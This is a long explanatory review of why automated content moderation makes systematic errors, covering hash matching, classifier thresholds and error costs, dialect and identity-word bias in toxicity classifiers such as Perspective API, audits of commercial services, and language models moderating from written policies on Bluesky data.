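# Causes of Systematic Errors in Automated Content Moderation

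## How automated moderation works and how its errors are explained

Automated moderation is the use of software to detect, remove, restrict or rank down content and accounts under a platform's rules or the law. Spam filters and lists of banned words came first. In 2007, YouTube announced Content ID, which looks for copies of copyrighted recordings. In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA to find known images of child sexual abuse. From 2017 on, the large platforms added machine-learning models that can also assess new material (Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). The Board is an independent body of human-rights experts that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

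Such systems can act against content or accounts that broke no rule (over-enforcement, or false positives) or fail to act on those that did (under-enforcement, or false negatives). Some of these errors are random, but systematic errors recur in a pattern, such as by language, group, topic or image, and do not average out over many decisions. In March 2021, for example, a bug led Twitter to suspend users for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis", according to a teaching chapter by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Other patterns are subtler. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that, among the tweets with the highest scores for hatefulness, 38% on average across languages were profane or aggressive but targeted no protected group.

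### The path of a post

When a user uploads a picture with a caption, the platform's software first checks whether the picture matches known content. It computes a hash, a short string of data that identifies the picture, and compares it with the hashes of known content in a matching bank. Changing the colour of one pixel changes the whole string of an ordinary cryptographic hash, so platforms use perceptual hashing, which records features such as shapes and corners and gives similar pictures similar hashes. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) describes the largest early test of this method. In the 24 hours after a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch in March 2019, users tried to upload versions of the video to Facebook about 1.5 million times. The software blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts before anyone could see them.

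Matching that is loose enough to catch altered copies also causes mistakes. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates this with three images: a false health headline, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar on top, and a near-identical picture in which two changed words make the headline true. A loose match removes all three, including the true headline, while a strict match misses the screenshot.

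If nothing matches, the post goes to a classifier, a model that scores how likely the post is to break a given rule. The model has learned from examples labelled by people. Trained moderators produce the most reliable labels, according to TSPA, but companies also use contractors, crowdworkers and reports from users. Some users misunderstand the rules or report innocent people to harass them.

At Meta, one system scores a post, and separate enforcement software determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. That software compares the score with a threshold, the value above which it acts. In a TSPA example with two thresholds, the software removes posts that score above 0.99 and queues those between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review.

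Reviewers cannot read the whole queue at once, so Meta ranks posts by how severe the possible harm is, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break a rule. Meta also rechecks some posts that software has already removed. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which summarises technical papers on Meta's review system, lists the criteria for choosing them as the type of post, the views it has had, and whether its score fell below a limit that staff set by hand. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of such queues, uses similar criteria to choose cases for checking the classifier's accuracy. Under these criteria, a harmless post that scored very high, or that few people saw, can miss the check, and then only its author is likely to notice the mistake.

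Reviewers' decisions go back into the training data, which usually improves the model, but TSPA warns that this can create a feedback loop. If a model wrongly gives some kind of content high scores, reviewers see more of that content, and any bias in their reviews adds more of the same kind of wrong label to the training data.

A removal may also count against the account as a strike. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024), a user's first strike on Facebook brings a warning, and the second to sixth bring temporary limits on particular features. The seventh stops the user from posting for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and each later strike for thirty. According to Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025), strikes expire after a year, but a user can lose their account immediately for some violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation material.

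The last step is the appeal. If Meta finds that the post followed the rules, it restores the post and cancels the strike and the restriction. Platforms report a reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that they overturn, which leaves out decisions that nobody appealed. Restoring a post does not change the classifier, the threshold or the matching bank unless somebody passes the correction on.

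### Error rates at platform scale

Recall is the share of all violating content that the system acted on, and precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct. Raising one tends to lower the other.

Suppose users write 10 million posts, of which 10,000 break a rule. With a low threshold for removal, the classifier finds 90% of the violations and wrongly removes 0.1% of the harmless posts. With a higher threshold, it finds 60% of the violations and wrongly removes 0.01% of the harmless posts.

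| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Violating posts missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 47% | 86% |

At the loose threshold, more than half of the removals are mistakes, although the system wrongly removes only one harmless post in a thousand. This happens because harmless posts outnumber violating ones by 999 to 1. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not reveal this. It is 99.89% at the loose threshold, and a system that removed nothing would reach 99.9%. Kayyali warns that a platform can call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several measurements.

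Gillespie (2018), in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, an excerpt from his book on moderation, cites a nudity detector with a claimed accuracy of 94% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If it caught 94% of violations in the example above, it would make 9,400 correct removals and 499,500 wrong ones. (Platforms' own reports give a figure that they call prevalence, but it is the estimated share of content views that were views of violating content, so it cannot simply replace the one-in-a-thousand used here.)

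Gillespie's main point about scale is that it makes rare cases common. He quotes a Twitter executive who said in 2014 that a one-in-a-million chance happened 500 times a day on the service. At that volume, a moderator no longer meets unusual cases one by one and has to handle hundreds of identical ones by a procedure. For Gillespie, whether a few false positives matter then depends on whether they are "idiosyncratic or systemic". An occasional baby photo marked as pornography is a problem for the family that posted it, but a detector that misreads black skin in ways it does not misread white skin raises a question of equal treatment.

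The same example shows how an average can hide a systematic error. At the loose threshold, the overall false-positive rate is 0.1%, but one group, which writes 5% of the harmless posts, could face a rate of 0.5%. That group would lose about 2,500 of its 499,500 harmless posts, a quarter of all wrongful removals, while everyone else's rate would be about 0.08%. The totals and precision would be unchanged, so a report that gave only those figures would not reveal the disparity. Kayyali similarly objects that the 10 to 20% error rate companies have often quoted for automated moderation is very unlikely to fall evenly on all users.

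Strikes widen the difference. If two people each publish 1,000 harmless posts and comments in a year, one facing the 0.1% rate and the other the 0.5% rate, the first can expect one strike and the second five. The chance of reaching seven strikes, when Facebook's posting bans begin, is about 1 in 12,000 for the first person and nearly 1 in 4 for the second. These figures assume that each wrongful removal brings a strike, that none is reversed, and that the errors occur independently.

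### Choosing a threshold

Where a platform should put the threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, C_r the cost of a wrongful removal and C_m the cost of a missed violation. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p)C_r. The expected cost of leaving it up is pC_m. Removal is at least as good a choice when (1 − p)C_r ≤ pC_m, which rearranges to:

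p ≥ C_r / (C_r + C_m)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 0.9, and in the reverse case it falls to 0.1. The same rule applies to the choice between the two settings in the table. The loose threshold removes 11,991 posts that the strict one leaves up, and 3,000 of them, or a quarter, are violations. Removing all 11,991 is justified only if C_r/(C_r + C_m) is 0.25 or less, which means a missed violation must be at least three times as bad as a wrongful removal.

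The formula doesn't specify whose costs to count. A law that fines a platform for leaving illegal posts up raises the company's C_m, which lowers its best threshold unless C_r also rises.

Human review adds a third option. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) analyzes this option for medical decisions, assuming that the reviewer never errs. Applied to moderation, if a review costs h, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to leave a post up when p is below h/C_m, remove it when p is at least 1 − h/C_r, and send it to a reviewer otherwise. When review costs too much, no posts are sent to reviewers and the simple rule applies again. TSPA's thresholds of 0.8 and 0.99 would be optimal under this policy if a wrongful removal cost as much as 100 reviews and a missed violation only as much as 1.25 reviews. Such a low cost for a missed violation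 is hard to believe for hate speech, which is TSPA's example. A more likely reason for a lower threshold like 0.8 is the number of available reviewers, which TSPA lists among the factors that determine thresholds in practice.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) finds that when the number of reviews is fixed, they are best used on the cases scored closest to 0.5, where the software is least sure. This suits a system where both kinds of error matter equally. Meta's queue instead gives weight to severity and speed of spread, because its aim is to prevent as much harm as possible.

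The cost rule assumes that scores are true probabilities, so that nine in ten posts with a score of 0.9 are violations. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested this assumption on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks and found that all six general-purpose language models in the main comparison were overconfident. Rescaling each model's scores with a single number reduced the calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual correctness, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

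A score that is well calibrated on a test set may be wrong on a real platform. Suppose a score of 0.9 is exactly right on a test set where half the items are harmful, so the odds of a violation are 9 to 1. If only one post in a thousand on the platform is a violation, and both kinds of post otherwise look as they did in the test, the odds for the same post drop to about 9 to 999, or a probability just under 1%. The score must also be calibrated within each group. If it is too high for posts in one dialect, a single threshold removes those posts at a lower actual probability of violation than other posts.

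### Four explanations of systematic error

A pattern of mistakes could begin at any stage of the pipeline. The proposed explanations differ over which stage is responsible, and they can be tested because each implies that a different change should alter the errors.

A system's objective is what its makers build or tune it to achieve, as expressed in its training labels, its target metrics and the weight it gives each kind of error. TSPA comes closest to blaming the objective when it traces errors to poor labels and the choice of threshold, though it lists many other causes too. Gorwa and colleagues give an example from copyright enforcement. YouTube designed Content ID largely to satisfy rights holders who might sue. A rights holder can have a matching video taken down or take a share of its advertising revenue, while an uploader whose use was lawful may need months and legal help to prove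 it.

Targets can also distort a moderation system. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a platform tells its staff to raise the share of removed posts that software found before any user complained. Staff can meet that target by having the software remove more posts of every kind, including harmless ones.

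If the objective causes the errors, changing the labels, metrics or thresholds while keeping the same type of model should change the errors. In the worked example, the strict threshold cuts wrongful removals by 90%, but the group that had a quarter of them could still have a quarter of the remainder. A threshold change that lowers the total but not each group's share reduces the harm without addressing the cause of the pattern.

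**Alignment** here means how closely a model's decisions follow the rule and purpose its operator has stated. TSPA adds that the model must also make those decisions for the right reasons, and describes a filter that catches one type of spam by the format of the main sender's email addresses, which works only until the sender changes the format. If poor alignment explains the errors, the model is failing to apply rules and targets that may be perfectly sensible, so a better model in the same setting should remove the errors.

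Meta now takes this position about its own mistakes. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These results come from the company's own early tests, and the 60% reduction is hard to interpret without the starting figure. Hu's benchmark gives independent evidence that the choice of model matters, though mostly for small open models. Given the same items and instructions, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. A version of the Llama model with added training in step-by-step reasoning flagged 17% of the harmless items and missed 21% of the harmful ones. A benchmark doesn't include strikes, queues or appeals, so it can't show how much a better model would reduce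 a platform's problems.

**Oversight** is the checking and correction of automated decisions through reviewers, appeals, audits or outside bodies. The Oversight Board is the most prominent advocate of the view that weak oversight explains moderation errors. It accepts that automation is essential given the volume of content, but argues that classifiers become imprecise without regular audits and retraining, and that decisions made at machine speed leave people little chance to intervene. Penalties can then accumulate until an account is disabled.

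If weak oversight causes the errors, effective review should remove them. But Gillespie describes reviewers who have seconds for each complaint, whose employers often rate them on speed as well as accuracy, and who usually see a post without its context. If errors persist after that kind of review, an advocate of oversight can fairly reply that nobody has yet tried effective review. A fair test needs reviewers with enough time, context and authority to overturn the system's decisions, and a way to feed their corrections back into it.

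**Deployment structure and governance.** Deployment structure is how a model connects to other parts of the moderation system: where the platform uses it, what its output triggers, what is shared or reused, and whether corrections flow back. Governance is who sets the rules, budgets, thresholds and remedies, and to whom they answer. When Facebook joined an industry database of terrorist-content fingerprints in 2016, it said that matches would be reviewed further, not blocked automatically. Gorwa and colleagues point out that by 2019 it was blocking uploads automatically. This change in what a match triggered required no change in the matching itself, but it meant that a false match could now stop a user from publishing, where before it would have taken a moment of a reviewer's time.

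Gorwa and colleagues go further, arguing that even a well-optimised system can make moderation harder to inspect, entrench unfair treatment and hide the fact that decisions about speech are political. A "perfectly 'accurate'" classifier for toxic speech would still affect groups unequally, because someone has to choose which notion of offence the labels reflect. They note that Facebook once wrote rules that were meant to treat all races alike but gave no protection to sub-categories such as "black children". A model that applied those rules without mistakes would have applied the injustice faster. Under the definitions used here, such removals and omissions are not errors, because they follow the rules. Part of their argument is therefore about bad rules, and measuring false positives can neither confirm nor refute that part.

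Others blame how the work is organised. Gillespie attributes many apparent mistakes to gaps between the people who write policy, the contractors who apply a simplified version of it and the users whose complaints must fit the platform's menu of categories. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), he questions the usual justification for automation, that the size of platforms makes it inevitable, and doubts that they should automate moderation even if they could do it well. In *Automation in Moderation* (2020), the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba argues that laws which demand fast removal without clear obligations push platforms to block too much, and that these laws rest on misplaced faith in a technical solution to a social and political problem. Evelyn Douek, another legal scholar, similarly urges regulators to look at the whole system rather than at single posts.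 The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote in 2026 that failures of automated moderation are a predictable result of using it for complex judgements about language and culture at scale. It also allowed that models might become more precise over time, which leaves some room for the alignment explanation.

If structure or governance causes the errors, they should persist when the model is replaced and change when connections, budgets or accountability change. Without this test, any failure could be blamed on structure or governance, because someone in charge always chose the model, the labels and the number of reviewers.

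| Explanation | What should move the errors | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | New labels, metrics or thresholds | The same pattern after those change |
| Alignment | A better model in the same setting | The same pattern under a clearly better model |
| Oversight | Review with time, context and power to reverse | The same pattern despite such review |
| Deployment structure or governance | New connections, budgets or accountability | Errors that vanish with a new model and nothing else changed |

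One error can have several causes, and platforms seldom change one thing at a time, as the Oversight Board's breast cancer case illustrates. An Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture made up of eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Meta's rules allowed nudity for medical education, and the picture had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese, but a nudity classifier removed the post. The model had missed an exception in the rule, which is a failure of alignment, and Meta had also connected the classifier's output directly to removal, without human review. After the Board took up the case, Meta improved the software's ability to pick up context, including text inside images, and deployed the change in July 2021. Over 30 days in February and March 2023, the change helped send an additional 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of having the software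 remove them. Meta combined better detection with a different route for doubtful posts, under pressure from an outside body, so the figure cannot show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show how many of the 2,500 posts the reviewers left up.

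## Toxicity classifiers that flag dialect and identity words

A toxicity classifier scores a comment for how rude or abusive it is. Researchers have studied Perspective API more than any other such tool, because Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. Its API, or interface, lets other organisations' software send in text and get a score back. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

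According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, and new requests for access end in February 2026. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone service.

Toxicity classifiers are trained on comments that people have rated, and the label is often the majority vote. Training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model gets no information about why a comment is toxic, so it can rely on anything that predicts the label, such as a threat, a swear word or the name of a group. A harmless word can therefore raise a comment's score if it occurs mostly in abusive comments, even when the raters judged every comment correctly. If raters read a dialect as rude, the labels are wrong and the model learns to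 repeat the raters' mistake.

### Identity words

Jigsaw's own researchers documented the problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). They trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Early models built on this data gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments, while "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 868 comments in the same data contain "gay" and that 57.4% of them are toxic, compared with 9.6% of the general test set.

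The network could use context, but its training data contained too few harmless comments with the word "gay" to correct its reliance on the word. So Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. They checked 1,000 of them and found that 99.5% were. For each of the worst-affected words, they added enough passages to bring the proportion of toxic examples among those containing the word down to the average. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained a control model with 4,620 random passages instead.

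They then tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity words into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". For each word t they compared the false-positive rate on sentences containing that word, FPR_t, with the rate on the whole test set, FPR, and added up the gaps:

false-positive equality difference = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

A model that treated all the words alike would score zero. The original model scored 74.13, the control 77.72 and the corrected model 52.94. These totals presumably add up the ten training runs of each model, since a single model tested on about 50 words could not score much above 50. The correction removed 29% of the disparity and barely changed performance on ordinary comments.

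### Dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined how crowdworkers had labelled two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, with categories such as "offensive", "abusive" and "hateful". They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that links vocabulary to the ethnic make-up of the places people tweet from. Tweets that appeared to be in African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

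Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. For the "abusive" label in the larger collection, the corresponding rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. Yet in the smaller collection the classifier's overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, because raters had labeled so many of those tweets offensive that a model could match the labels most of the time by doing the same.

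These rates are also accurate only if the raters' labels are correct. If raters labelled some ordinary tweets as offensive, the actual false-positive rate for African American English is even higher.

The bias against African American English appears across datasets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets, and all five tended to predict abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English. Sap and colleagues found the same bias in Perspective, which gave "I saw his ass yesterday", a neutral sentence in African American English, a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. Across 100,000 random tweets, however, the correlation between this dialect and Perspective's score was only 0.06, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections.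 The smaller collection came from searching tweets for terms listed in a hate speech database, so it contains far more disputed vocabulary than everyday tweets do.

To find out how much the raters' assumptions mattered, Sap and colleagues had new crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets, with five raters per tweet. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race.

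| Tweets in African American English | Text only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could be offensive to anyone": yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Offensive to you": yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the text-only group were statistically significant except the one for "offensive to you" among workers who were told the dialect. So context that a classifier never receives changed how people judged the same words. It is harder to say how far the new ratings are better, because the instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Some workers may have just complied, or may not have wanted to seem prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were white. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), adds that information about an author's race can sometimes strengthen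 a rater's prejudice instead of suppressing it.

### Five commercial services in 2024

Companies that sell moderation software have had years to respond to both studies. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested whether the problems persisted. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. The text was all in English and came from four public datasets, with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless items.

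The table gives results for the three datasets of human-written text. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmless items the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful items it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments (long, explicit) | HateXplain (short, explicit) | SBIC (stereotypes and implied hate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% |
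| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% |

Among the first three datasets, Perspective wrongly flags harmless text least often on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw itself published, and much more often on the other two. On the fourth, ToxiGen, which is largely machine-written hate without slurs, it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless items but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

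Services tended to flag harmless text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. In the most extreme case, Google's service labeled 385 of ToxiGen's 400 items about Jewish people as toxic. Half of the items were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

A gap like that could arise because a dataset contains harder examples for one group than for another. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues took about 35,000 sentences and changed only the identity word, replacing a minority term with its majority counterpart. The method follows Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, notes that toxicity classifiers rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. In the 2024 tests, LGBTQIA+ terms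 raised the score on every service. The average increase for "gay" was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people mostly lowered the score relative to "white", which may explain some of the missed hate against that group.

The researchers also read 928 of the false positives. Neutral sentences flagged only because of an identity word made up 6% of Perspective's errors, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services. Jigsaw had reported this problem in its own classifier in 2017 and later ran a public competition on it, so its fixes may well have worked. But Perspective also made many mistakes over slurs, which lowers the share of every other kind of error. "Gay" was still among the words that contributed most to Perspective's false positives on HateXplain.

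### Labels, cues and a shared score

The objective explanation, that the labels are a poor proxy for harm, fits the dialect errors best. A better model could reduce the 46.3% figure, which counts departures from the labels, but it could not detect that the labels are mistaken. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point out that African American English is a variety of English, the language for which the field has the most data, so a shortage of data can't be the only cause. The direct test would be to collect ratings with the dialect shown to raters, train a new classifier on them and measure its errors. Sap and colleagues collected such ratings and showed that the labels change, but they did not train a classifier on the new labels.

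Perspective's labels were also based on a looser definition of toxicity than the one Jigsaw gave users, which was that a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* reports that the instructions to raters required only one of these conditions. The link between the two is also doubtful, since in one experiment people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

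Identity words fit the alignment explanation better, because there the model relied on surface cues. Jigsaw never meant to penalise people for mentioning that they are gay, and this could happen even if every rater was right. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) similarly argues that a model may learn and amplify a false association with dialect even from perfect labels. HateCheck, a public set of test sentences, shows how specific the learning is. Four models scored between 18% and 40% on slurs that a group had reclaimed but handled harmless profanity almost perfectly, presumably because it is common in training data.

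Alignment does not fully explain these errors, because better models do not remove them in every language. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the safety-software company Tuteliq, tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to recent language models trained for moderation, in eleven languages. More capable systems were better at separating hateful sentences from harmless look-alikes in nine of the languages, but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters. Stronger models therefore help where training data is rich, which widens the gap between languages.

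Attempts to remove bias (debiasing) have had partial success, and they make the two explanations harder to separate. Dixon and colleagues kept the network's design and changed only the mix of training examples, which reduced the disparity by 29%. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* describes a less laborious method, which gives some training comments more weight than others until identity words no longer predict the label. It worked about as well as adding data. Both methods correct the model's behavior by changing what it learns from. Both also depend on a list of words to protect, but the 2024 audit found false positives driven by words such as "israeli" and "chinese", which aren't on the usual lists of minority terms but often occur alongside those terms in hateful text.

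One remedy that Garg and colleagues tried was to hide identity words from the model. This makes hate speech harder to detect, because identifying it often depends on knowing whom a sentence attacks. Sabadin and colleagues warn that simply making a classifier less sensitive to a dialect also reduces protection for the people who speak it.

Part of the structural explanation is that one supplier provides a general score to many customers, each of whom sets a threshold. Perspective's documentation discusses how a score of 0.7 differs from one of 0.9. According to *Lost in Moderation*, most of the other services give their customers no such guidance, and Google tells its customers not to rely on its scores for accuracy.

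AUC helps to show how much of a classifier's error comes from a badly chosen threshold, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 83%, although it classified only 62% of the items correctly. A lower threshold would have caught much of the hate that it missed. On HateXplain, Perspective's AUC was 70% and Google's was 52%. Google's service ranked hateful and harmless text almost at random, so no threshold could make it accurate. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) observe in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the choice of threshold can also drastically change how much bias a study finds.

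The way a site uses a classifier's scores helps explain who is harmed by its errors and how widely. Dixon and colleagues imagine three websites using the same biased model, which gives comments about being gay inflated toxicity scores. If a site deletes every comment above a threshold, people who write about being gay lose their comments. If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish them as they go, those people's comments appear earlier than everyone else's. If a site publishes all reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may make no difference to them.

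Perspective's errors spread beyond moderation because AI developers used it to filter toxic text out of language models' training data and then to grade the finished models. A filter that removes too much African American English leaves a model with less of it to learn from, and grading with the same bias will not reveal the gap. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without version numbers or a list of changes. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic, so a customer with a fixed threshold could have ended up with a very different policy without changing anything.

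The model's structure is a secondary cause here, because it would not link "gay" with abuse if the classifier had not learned that false association. How much the labels and the model each contribute is less certain for commercial tools than for the academic classifiers, whose training data is public. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* concludes that outsiders can measure Perspective's disparities but can't establish whether they come from the choice of raters, their instructions or the text they saw. Unless Jigsaw releases the annotation records, that will remain true after the service closes.

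### Disagreement about what is toxic

One objection to this line of research is that if reasonable people disagree about whether a comment is toxic, no single label is correct, and a "false positive" is only a disagreement with the raters the company hired. Borkan and colleagues, who built toxicity models at Jigsaw, call toxicity "inherently complex and subjective". In Sap and colleagues' experiment, two workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for that question and 0.30 for whether the tweet offended the worker personally.

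The objection weakens some of the evidence. On millions of unlabelled tweets, Sap and colleagues' classifier gave those in African American English about twice the average probability of being offensive (39% against 19%). Reading this as bias requires assuming, as they openly do, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

Disagreement about what counts as toxic has little effect on tests that swap one word. These tests only require people to agree that "Some people are gay" should get the same score as "Some people are straight", even if no one knows what the right score is. That is much easier to get than agreement about toxicity.

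Disagreement among raters is also systematic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared people's toxicity ratings with their identities and beliefs. Raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to find anti-Black language toxic and more likely to find African American English toxic. On anti-Black text, Perspective's scores matched these raters' judgements more closely than other raters'. A majority vote among raters therefore favours whichever outlook is more common among the people hired.

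*Lost in Moderation* tried to limit unreliable labels by using only items on which at least three annotators agreed. Two of its authors then reread a sample of each service's false positives. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% to be hateful after all and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. They still thought most of the flags were wrong, though they had a stake in the result.

Sabadin and colleagues compare each system with an individual native speaker who rates the same sentences. This standard accounts for hard cases, because sentences that people disagree about lower the human score too. The software scored lower than the human in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language.

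*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* proposes that any successor to Perspective report how much raters agree about a comment and record which groups of raters disagree. Such a score would have flagged many of the tweets in Sap and colleagues' data as contested. A website that deletes comments automatically would still need a cut-off, and someone would have to decide whose objection is enough to remove a comment.

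## Language models that moderate from a written policy

The classifiers in the previous section learned from labelled comments, not from the rule behind the labels. A large language model can take the rule as an input. The prompt contains the post and the platform's policy, written in ordinary language, and the model returns a decision, usually with reasons. Researchers call this method policy-as-prompt. Social media companies, including Meta, increasingly use language models for moderation.

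*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025 and that anyone can download and run. A developer supplies a written policy, and the model reasons through it and produces a label and an explanation. The developer can change the policy by editing the text, whereas an ordinary classifier would need new labels and new training.

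This method is the best test so far of the alignment explanation, because the rule is explicit and the models are far more capable than a tool like Perspective. If errors arise because models fail to follow the rule, this method should eliminate most of them.

Errors could persist because the model misapplies the rule, because it lacks context, or because people disagree with the rule itself. Suppose a platform bans the use of slurs to attack people for their race. A model that removes a post quoting a slur to condemn it has misapplied the rule, since the rule and the post contained all the information it needed. If a post greets a friend with the slur, the right decision depends on who is speaking to whom, and that context may be missing from both the rule and the post. If the platform instead bans every use of the slur, a model that removes the greeting has applied the rule correctly, so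 anyone who thinks the greeting should stay up disagrees with the rule.

A more capable model should misapply rules less often and might infer some of the missing context, but it would follow a bad rule at least as closely as a weaker model.

### A comparison on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky publishes both its posts and its moderation labels, so outsiders can compare other moderation systems with the one it uses. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 4,000 posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's labels, and a third settled disagreements.

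The table shows results for the random posts when the prompt included Bluesky's full policy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
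| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

The best model, Gemini, has an F1 nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, but the gain comes entirely from higher recall. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke a rule. Bluesky's system found about 3 of them and flagged nothing else, while Gemini found about 18 and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts. Half of Gemini's additional flags were mistakes, so by the rule given earlier, switching to Gemini is worthwhile only if a missed violation is at least as bad as a wrongful action. If the error rate in this small sample held across the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts the researchers collected from ten months of 2025, Gemini would have wrongly flagged roughly 17 million of them.

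It is also unclear why Bluesky's system missed so much. Software from the company Hive assigns six of the nine main labels, such as those for pornography and self-harm, and human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The low recall could come from a weak model, a cautious threshold or too few moderators to see most posts. A cautious threshold also tends to produce perfect precision. The comparison therefore changes more than the model, so it is not a clean test of the alignment explanation.

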